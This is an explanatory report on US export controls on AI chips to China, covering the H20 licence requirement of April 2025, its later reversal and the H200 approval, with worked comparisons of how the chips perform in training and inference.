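# US loosening of AI chip exports to China: the H20 ban, its reversal and the H200 approval

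## How the United States controls AI chip sales to China

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship these chips to Chinese buyers. The government mostly tightened the rules over the next two and a half years. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had built to fall just outside the rules. That summer the administration agreed to allow H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200.

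### Licences and the agency that grants them

An export licence is government permission for a named seller to ship a stated quantity of a controlled product to a named buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. Its list of controlled goods describes each product by its technical characteristics and sets out which destinations require a licence. The government restricts only a small percentage of American technology exports to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

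Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind its powers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without first asking for public comment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends the speed of the agency's first chip rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. BIS can also use this power to loosen controls quickly. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 took effect the day it was published.

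Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other reviewing agencies apply to applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against listed conditions. The first chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a presumption of denial for AI chips bound for China, but case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to Chinese plants whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. For those plants, officials would weigh the level of the technology, the customers and the owner's compliance plans.

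The choice of policy also affects which companies apply for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The agency predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they don't expect a refusal. Officials can still refuse an application. A licence only permits a shipment, so the number of chips that licences cover (approved chips) can differ widely from the number that reach buyers (delivered chips).

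### How the rules measure a chip

AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Engineers measure both in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. They give the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOP per second.

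No real workload reaches a chip's advertised peak, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is called its utilisation. For example, a chip with a peak of 989 teraFLOPS and 40 percent utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Ten thousand such chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

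The export rules use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register text of the 2023 rule defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the factor of 2 converts steps into the operations that manufacturers list on their data sheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with less precision, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on one scale. In practice, TPP is the peak speed in teraFLOPS times the number of bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

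Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, illustrates the calculation. Nvidia lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, about 989 teraFLOPS. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Half of the listed 8-bit figure of 3,958 is 1,979, and multiplying that by 8 also gives about 15,800.

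Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* (2023) lists the H20 at 296 teraFLOPS with sparsity, which means 148 teraFLOPS without it and a TPP of 2,368.

Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents to add them up, where one unit is the peak computing rate of one H100. An H200 counts as about one and an H20 as about 0.15. The conversion ignores memory, so it reflects performance better for some kinds of work than for others.

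### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS justified the 2022 rule on military and human rights grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. The rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later renamed TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at a time, which must constantly pass results to one another.

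The H100 met both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links of 900 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence under this control only if it met both, so Nvidia made versions of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, with slower links and sold them in China as the H800 and A800. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the two chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

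BIS took much the same view of the gap, writing in October 2023 that some chips outside the rule offered ["nearly comparable AI model training capability"]. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the licence requirement. This change alone brought the H800 and A800 under control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists them among the products that Nvidia could no longer sell in China without a licence, along with the A100, the H100 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090.

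BIS also tried to anticipate that chipmakers might design smaller chips, which buyers could combine to match the power of one large chip. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A small chip with a high performance density can need a licence even when its TPP is modest. Chips somewhat below the main limits go through a lighter procedure. The exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence.

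The 2023 rule thus drew four lines for data-centre chips, and the H20 clears every one of them:

| A chip falls under the rule if it has | The exporter needs | The H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | A licence | TPP is about half the limit |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | A licence | Density is too low |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | To notify BIS | TPP is 32 too low |
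| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | To notify BIS | Density is too low |

The third row shows how closely Nvidia designed its chips around the rule. The H20's density is well inside the controlled range, and the chip escaped control only because its TPP was 32 points, a little over 1 percent, below the threshold. Its density is low because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing power removed. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives figures for two weaker chips that also fall just under the thresholds. The L20 has a density of 3.13, against a threshold of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against a threshold of 1,600.

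Nvidia also responded quickly. BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described all three chips on 9 November, when Nvidia already had product samples. They also reported that one of the three, the H20, ran large language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100, despite having 15 percent of the H100's computing rate. Inference often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can read from its memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory.

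The 2022 and 2023 rules each limited only some properties of a chip, so Nvidia could keep the others high. Nvidia could meet the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips, and the 2023 rule by reducing processing power while keeping memory fast. The licence requirement of April 2025 then stopped H20 sales, and the January 2026 rule limits both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP).

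The officials who set the numerical limits knew they were also defining what companies could still sell, so all this was not simply evasion. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary when BIS wrote both rules, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, so long as the best ones stay with the United States and its allies.

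According to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the 2023 rule also required companies headquartered in China to have a licence to receive controlled chips anywhere in the world, which closed off purchases through foreign subsidiaries. BIS knew of reports that Chinese companies were using controlled chips in data centres abroad, but it only asked for public comment on possible rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet.

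### Two aims in dispute

The controls were originally meant to deny China good chips, and so limit its AI and the military uses of that AI. Members of Congress who oppose the loosening still make a similar argument. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports their concern that weaker controls could erode the American lead in AI, particularly if the government does not enforce its licence reviews strictly.

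Supporters of the sales instead want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's products find it hard to switch, and each sale Nvidia makes is a sale lost to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

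The worry behind the second aim predates the Trump administration's policy. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that overly broad controls would leave a gap for foreign products, some of them Chinese, to fill. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. History also gives some support to denying exports. The Congressional Research Service notes in a companion report on advanced semiconductors that the more permissive policy before 2018 earned revenue for American firms but also helped China develop its own competitive capabilities.

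Until 2025 the government could pursue both aims by blocking sales of the strongest chips and allowing sales of weaker ones. The H200 makes that compromise much harder because it computes about as fast as the H100, a main target of the original controls. Which aim should take priority depends largely on how many good chips China can make itself. If Huawei and other Chinese designers can meet their customers' demand, blocking an Nvidia sale does little to limit China's computing power and gives the sale to a Chinese competitor. If they can't, each imported chip adds to China's total computing power, and the Chinese companies would sell every chip they could make whether or not Nvidia was allowed to sell there.

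### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on AI chips for China, with limits on computing power and link speed.
- 17 October 2023: BIS drops the link-speed condition and adds performance density, which puts the A800 and H800 under control.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, and sales stop.
- July 2025: The administration assures Nvidia that it can resume H20 shipments.
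- August 2025: News breaks that the government will take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.
- October 2025: President Trump meets President Xi Jinping in South Korea and says afterwards that they discussed chip purchases but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, a date given by JD Supra.
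- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: Nvidia halts H200 sales to China.

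## What the H20 and H200 can do in training and inference

The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads from its memory only 1.2 times as fast. It is therefore far better at AI work limited by arithmetic speed and only slightly better at work limited by memory speed. The H200 figures below come from Nvidia, with the computing rates halved to exclude the speedup from sparsity. The H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale.

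| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 16-bit numbers | 148 teraFLOPS | 989 teraFLOPS | 6.7 times |
| Peak rate, 8-bit numbers | 296 teraFLOPS | 1,979 teraFLOPS | 6.7 times |
| Memory size | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second | 1.2 times |
| Chip-to-chip link speed | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second | Equal |
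| TPP | 2,368 | About 15,800 | 6.7 times |

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the H200 has over six times the H20's computing power, which fits the table. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a figure of 13 times, but only because it compares the H200's rate with sparsity to the H20's rate without it.

### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

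To run a model, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Engineers call work compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the reading does.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a chip processes many tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times after reading it once. This makes training mostly compute-bound. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that prompt processing is similar, because the whole prompt is available from the start and the chip can work on all its tokens in parallel.

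When writing the answer, however, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. A chip serving a single user has to read the parameters again for each token, and most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it does. A chip with fast memory but modest arithmetic capacity, like the H20, therefore loses little at this stage.

Prompt processing usually depends more on arithmetic and text generation more on memory, but this varies with the workload. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, finds that very short and very long prompts make prompt processing more dependent on memory, and that serving many users at once makes text generation more dependent on arithmetic.

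### A training run on each chip

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips at 35 percent utilisation. The time it takes is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the peak rate of each chip and the utilisation:

- H200: 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days.
- H20: 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 38.6 million seconds, or about 447 days.

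To finish in 67 days, the developer would need about 334,000 H20s. This is probably an underestimate, because it assumes that the larger cluster reaches the same utilisation. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20 with the H800, which has the same computing rate as the H200, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, training cost 3.12 times as much per token on H20s. Together, the rental prices and the cost ratio imply that one H800 did the work of about nine H20s, compared with 6.7 based on peak rates. The paper also reports that training across a large number of H20s causes scaling problems.

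Unlike the H20, the H200 is a mainstream training chip. It uses the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on Hopper chips. The extra memory seems to help a little even in training. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested both chips in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and measured 34,107 tokens per second on an H200 and 30,271 on an H100 at a power limit of 700 watts. The H100 was faster at low power limits.

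### Generating text on each chip

Now suppose a chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token it generates. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, would require about this much. Dividing memory bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives the highest possible speed for a single user:

- H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens per second.
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second.

The H20 thus reaches 83 percent of the H200's speed with 15 percent of its computing rate.

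Companies rarely dedicate a chip to one user, though. They batch requests so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every user's next token. With ten users, the ceiling on total output rises to about 690 tokens per second on the H200 and 570 on the H20. Total output keeps growing with the number of users until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

The H20 reaches its compute limit with far fewer users than the H200. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP for this 70-billion-parameter model. At peak 8-bit speed, an H20 can do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens per second, which it reaches with 37 users. An H200 can do it for about 14,100, which it reaches with 206. With 206 or more users, the H200 generates text 6.7 times as fast as the H20, the same advantage it has in training.

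In practice, batching usually helps less than this, because the chip must also store and read a separate cache of the model's intermediate results for each user's conversation. Users can't share these caches, so this part of the work stays memory-bound at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The caches must also fit in the memory left after the parameters are loaded. With 70 gigabytes of parameters, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left and an H200 has 71. If conversations are long, either chip could run out of memory before the batch is large enough to use all its computing power.

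Engineers can also exceed the single-user ceiling with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass over its parameters. This uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), Ant Group's engineers report that the technique raised single-user speed on a pair of eight-chip H20 servers from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174.

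### Measured inference performance

In the same work, Ant Group compared the H20 with the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Eight H20s, in a version with 141 gigabytes of memory each, generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user, against a reported 383.7 on B300s. The B300s were 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak computing rate at the precisions used and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The comparison probably favors the H20 somewhat, because Ant Group's engineers had tuned their own system heavily and took the B300 figure from elsewhere.

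The batching results resemble those in the worked example. In one configuration, each H20 generated 76.8 tokens per second with one request and 759.7 with a batch of 32. Total output rose about tenfold, while each user's speed fell to about 24 tokens per second.

Patel and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, and the claim has been widely repeated. The H20's memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher than the H100's (4.0 against 3.35 terabytes per second), so the claim is about right where memory is the only limit, but it looks wrong for a busy service. Zhang and colleagues got 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H20 server running DeepSeek-R1. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for an eight-chip H100 server, between three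 and four times as many. The prompts in the H100 test were about half as long and other settings differed, so the ratio is only a rough comparison of the chips, but those differences probably don't account for the whole gap.

Zhang and colleagues also observed the H20 reaching the limit of its computing power. With one request per chip, having the helper model guess more tokens ahead raised output by 21 percent, from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests per chip, it cut output by 18 percent, because the chip had become compute-bound and wasted processing time on rejected guesses.

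The H20 does better on cost. In tests by Yan and colleagues, it generated text at about the same speed as an H800, which has the same memory bandwidth as the H100. The H20 rented for about a third of the price, so each token cost 2.72 times as much on the H800.

The H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, but this helps less in some workloads than the specifications suggest. *AI Application Benchmarking* found the H200 only 10 percent faster at inference at 700 watts (2,418 tokens per second against 2,191).

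### Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of work

Training used to be almost entirely compute-bound. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are ordinary generated text, so a large part of this training is inference. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes generation as limited mainly by memory bandwidth, while updating the parameters requires high computing rates.

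Developers can generate text and update the model on separate groups of chips, and they often give generation the larger group. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at Alibaba that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 chips, using five for generation for every one that updated the model. The split was more even in a test described in *OrchestrRL* (2026), which used 40 H800s to generate text and 32 to update a 14-billion-parameter model.

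These ratios count chips used within reinforcement learning. Generation likely accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the chips, because memory-bound work leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The ratios also don't show how much of a frontier model's total training compute goes to reinforcement learning, and the H20's value to frontier developers depends heavily on that share.

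The H20's performance in generating text also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths problems with long reasoning and few steps, the H20s needed 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. On a game that took 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time. After each turn, the model has to process new input and a growing history, and this prompt processing is limited by computing power. Many tasks for AI agents, such as fixing software or using websites, also take many turns.

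The H20 was most useful alongside stronger chips. Gao and colleagues used 32 H800s to update the model and compared three groups of chips for generation, each costing roughly the same: 208 H20s, 72 H800s, or 64 H800s with 24 H20s. The mixed group was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone. A Chinese company that already owned H800s could therefore get more out of a shipment of H20s than one that had only H20s.

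### Was the H20 harmless because it was an inference chip?

One defense of the 2023 rule's neglect of memory is that frontier models come from training and the H20 is bad at training, so selling it only helps Chinese companies run models they already have. The 447-day training run partly supports this argument.

The Trump administration's public case for allowing H20 sales rested on the chip's age. In July 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). National security experts disputed this in ARI's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), calling the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". The disagreement is partly about which specification matters. The H20's computing rate was far behind by then,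 but its memory bandwidth was still higher than the H100's.

Opponents of the sales argued that inference now helps improve models. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025, gives three ways this happens: models generate synthetic data for training other models, they generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, and they can reason for longer before answering. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Lutnick* also makes the third point, saying that newer reasoning models rely on inference chips like the H20. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that China's fragmented computing infrastructure becomes less of a handicap as more of the work becomes inference.

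The number of H20s ordered also weakens the argument that the chip is harmless. IFP counted more than 1.3 million H20s on order by Chinese companies in April 2025. Their combined peak computing rate equals that of about 195,000 H200s, although using them together for training would be inefficient. IFP also notes that Tencent, one of the buyers, may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s.

The opponents have the stronger argument, because generation is now part of training and the H20 does some kinds of it cheaply. But they overstate the chip's strength when they cite its 20 percent advantage over the H100 without mentioning batch size. The H20 is well behind the H100 for busy services and for agents that take many turns.

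IFP proposed closing the gap in the rules by either controlling any data-centre chip packaged with restricted high-bandwidth memory or adding memory bandwidth to the measures that determine whether a chip needs a licence. In January 2026, BIS introduced a bandwidth limit as a condition for case-by-case review, but set it at 6,500 gigabytes per second, above the H200's 4,800.

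## The H20 licence requirement of April 2025

Either of IFP's proposals would have needed a new regulation, but the Trump administration had already found a faster way to stop H20 sales. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export the chip to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would apply "for the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator.

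### What the government required

The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report for the quarter to 27 April, lists the destinations as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), the other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. The requirement did not depend on computing power, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it by reducing the chip's computing power further, as it had done after the 2023 rule.

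The government told Nvidia that the licence requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The United States has restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, including chips too weak to need a licence for other uses. The export rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 teraFLOPS with 32-bit numbers (or 100,000 with 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet, about 1,200 cubic metres.

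This is a low threshold for an AI data centre. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach it, and that these would fit in less than half the permitted space. That figure is based on the H20's speed of 74 teraFLOPS in a shortened 32-bit format. At its full 32-bit speed of 44 teraFLOPS, the number rises to about 4,500, still far fewer than the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis at the time. The stated reason therefore applied to almost any large commercial cluster of H20s, including those with no connection to the Chinese military.

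After Nvidia's disclosure, IFP wrote that the government had found that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's filing supports only the weaker claim that the government saw a risk of the chips being used in supercomputers.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, faced the same requirement for its MI308. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), AMD listed the same destinations, said it expected to apply for licences and warned that it might not get them.

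### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

The government published no rule in April. The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in a client note, *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), that BIS had apparently sent each company an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, a BIS official privately tells a company that there is an unacceptable risk of its product being diverted or misused. Under BIS's existing regulations, the letter is enough to impose a licence requirement on that company.

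The letter also removed a difficulty with the supercomputer rule, which normally applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to believe, that its chips will end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia could have argued that it didn't know how ByteDance or Tencent would arrange their data centres, but that argument no longer mattered once BIS had informed it of the risk.

Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) notes that these letters go to individual companies. A competitor that hasn't received one can keep selling, which is presumably why BIS dealt with AMD separately. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS chose letters because they were quick and would keep Chinese buyers from stockpiling while officials worked on a new policy.

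The method also kept the decision private for six days. On 9 April, the day the government informed Nvidia, NPR reported in a story that IFP cites that the administration had backed off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. On 11 April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote to urge the commerce secretary and the head of BIS to restrict the chip, apparently unaware that they had already done so.

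### Why the requirement worked as a ban

Nvidia could still apply for licences, but the government had published no rule setting out the conditions an application had to meet. The requirement was also "indefinite", so Nvidia and its customers had no end date to plan around. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences. It granted none until July, according to Fortune (2025).

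The requirement also took effect immediately. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the government had allowed no grace period for selling chips already in stock. Nvidia couldn't fill orders it had accepted before 9 April. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported that the administration had barred the sales. Nvidia recorded most of the unsold stock as a loss.

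### What it cost Nvidia and AMD

The figures below are from Nvidia's filings and its results for the two quarters (Nvidia, 2025; Nvidia, 2025), except the second China revenue figure, which is from Fortune (2025).

| | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Quarter to 27 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China | $4.6 billion, all before 9 April | None |
| H20 sales lost | $2.5 billion | About $8 billion (forecast in May) |
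| Charge for unsold H20s and parts | $4.5 billion (first estimate: up to $5.5 billion) | $180 million recovered |
| Revenue billed to China | $5.5 billion of $44.1 billion (12.5 percent) | $2.8 billion of $46.7 billion (6 percent) |

The charge covers H20 stock that Nvidia no longer expected to sell and parts it had committed to buy. It was about $1 billion lower than the first estimate because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. Adding the charge to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would overstate the damage, because it would count the cost of many of the chips twice.

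Kress told investors in May that the H20 had no market outside China, but over the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million worth elsewhere and recovered $180 million of the charge.

The revenue shares are also approximate, because Nvidia records revenue by where it bills the customer, and the chips may go elsewhere. Still, the H20 clearly made up most of Nvidia's business in China and about a tenth of its revenue worldwide.

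Nvidia could afford the loss. It made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter of the charge, and its total revenue rose 6 percent the next quarter without any H20 sales to China. AMD's charge was larger relative to its profits. The company had warned of a charge of up to $800 million and booked about that much in the second quarter of 2025. AMD (2025) reported an operating loss of $134 million for that quarter. Without the charge, the company would have made an operating profit of over $650 million.

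### Why officials acted in April 2025

Officials gave little public explanation beyond the risk that the chips could be used in supercomputers. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Nellis and Freifeld that the department was following the president's directive to protect national and economic security. The reasons for the timing therefore have to be inferred from the events of the preceding months.

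The first of these was the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had sold legally in China until October 2023. IFP used this to argue that Washington had repeatedly closed gaps in its rules too late. The H20 was the obvious next gap, although V3 is better evidence about the H800 than about the H20.

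DeepSeek's success also raised demand for the H20, because Chinese companies wanted to run DeepSeek's low-cost models and running models is what the H20 does best. By early April, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth. Nvidia's quarterly revenue billed to China rose 2.2-fold over the year, from $2.5 billion to $5.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* gave a more than sixfold increase, but it compared the $16 billion in orders, which Nvidia would fill over several months, with revenue of roughly $2.5 billion from a single quarter a year earlier.

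The $16 billion figure looks about right, since Nvidia's H20 sales before the cut-off, the sales it lost in April and those it had expected by late July total $15.1 billion. Officials who wanted to block most of these sales had to act within weeks.

By then there was also a serious argument that inference chips help developers build frontier models. The letter's focus on memory bandwidth and link speed suggests officials had at least partly accepted it.

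Miller & Chevalier expected the letters to lead to a broader tightening of the chip controls, which largely did not happen. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, a measure from the last days of the Biden administration that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Two months later, the Trump administration reversed its position on China.

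### Nvidia's objection

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on the May earnings call that China would develop AI with or without American chips, and that shielding Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition would make them stronger rivals abroad. He said the $50 billion Chinese market was now "effectively closed to US industry", and that Nvidia couldn't weaken its Hopper chips further to comply.

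There was some early evidence for this. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that large Chinese data-centre companies were speeding up their tests of domestic chips, including Huawei's.

However, IFP expected demand to far exceed what Huawei could make, partly because Huawei depended on stockpiled foreign components. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI likewise judged Chinese supply too small and too scattered among developers for frontier training. If they were right, the ban at first left many Chinese orders unfilled, and Huawei would benefit mainly later, if the extra sales helped it expand.

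IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so blocking H20s would free manufacturing capacity for American buyers. This holds for future production but was much less true of the H20s and parts Nvidia already had, as the $4.5 billion charge shows.

### How many H20s China already had

No official count exists, but Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates Nvidia's chip sales in a similar way, from revenue and prices. IFP gives an average price of about $12,000 for an H20 and puts the number already in China at roughly 1 million, based on Nvidia having produced at least that many in 2024. The early 2025 sales then add:

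$4.6 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 380,000 chips

This gives a total of about 1.4 million H20s by 9 April 2025. At a price of $10,000, the early 2025 sales would come to 460,000 chips, but the total probably double-counts some chips that Nvidia made in 2024 and sold in early 2025. A reasonable range is 1 to 1.5 million. At the central estimate of 1.4 million, the chips' combined peak computing rate equals that of about 210,000 H100s.

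Another figure of 1 million is easy to confuse with IFP's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, drawing on Nikkei Asia, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had accumulated around 1 million H20s, about a year's supply. But TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025), a summary of Nikkei's reporting, reports that the companies had ordered $12 billion of chips, that several billion dollars' worth had shipped, and that it was unclear whether the rest had arrived. At $12,000 each, $12 billion buys 1 million chips, so Nikkei's figure is probably the number ordered. Nvidia's sales of $4.6 billion suggest that well under half of those chips reached China before the cut-off.

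### What three months without sales could change

By late July, Nvidia had lost $10.5 billion in sales, equivalent to about 875,000 H20s, or roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents. These chips would have increased China's stock of H20s by about 60 percent. Chinese companies had to do without this substantial capacity for serving users and generating text in reinforcement learning, or find it elsewhere.

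Some of them probably looked to the black market. Epoch AI notes that the requirement increased the incentive to smuggle chips.

The ban limited growth in China's computing capacity but did not reduce existing capacity, because the roughly 1.4 million H20s already there would keep working for years. The largest buyers had also prepared for it. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* attributes part of Nvidia's sales early in the year to customers stockpiling ahead of the curbs. A company with uninstalled H20s might hardly have noticed a three-month gap in deliveries.

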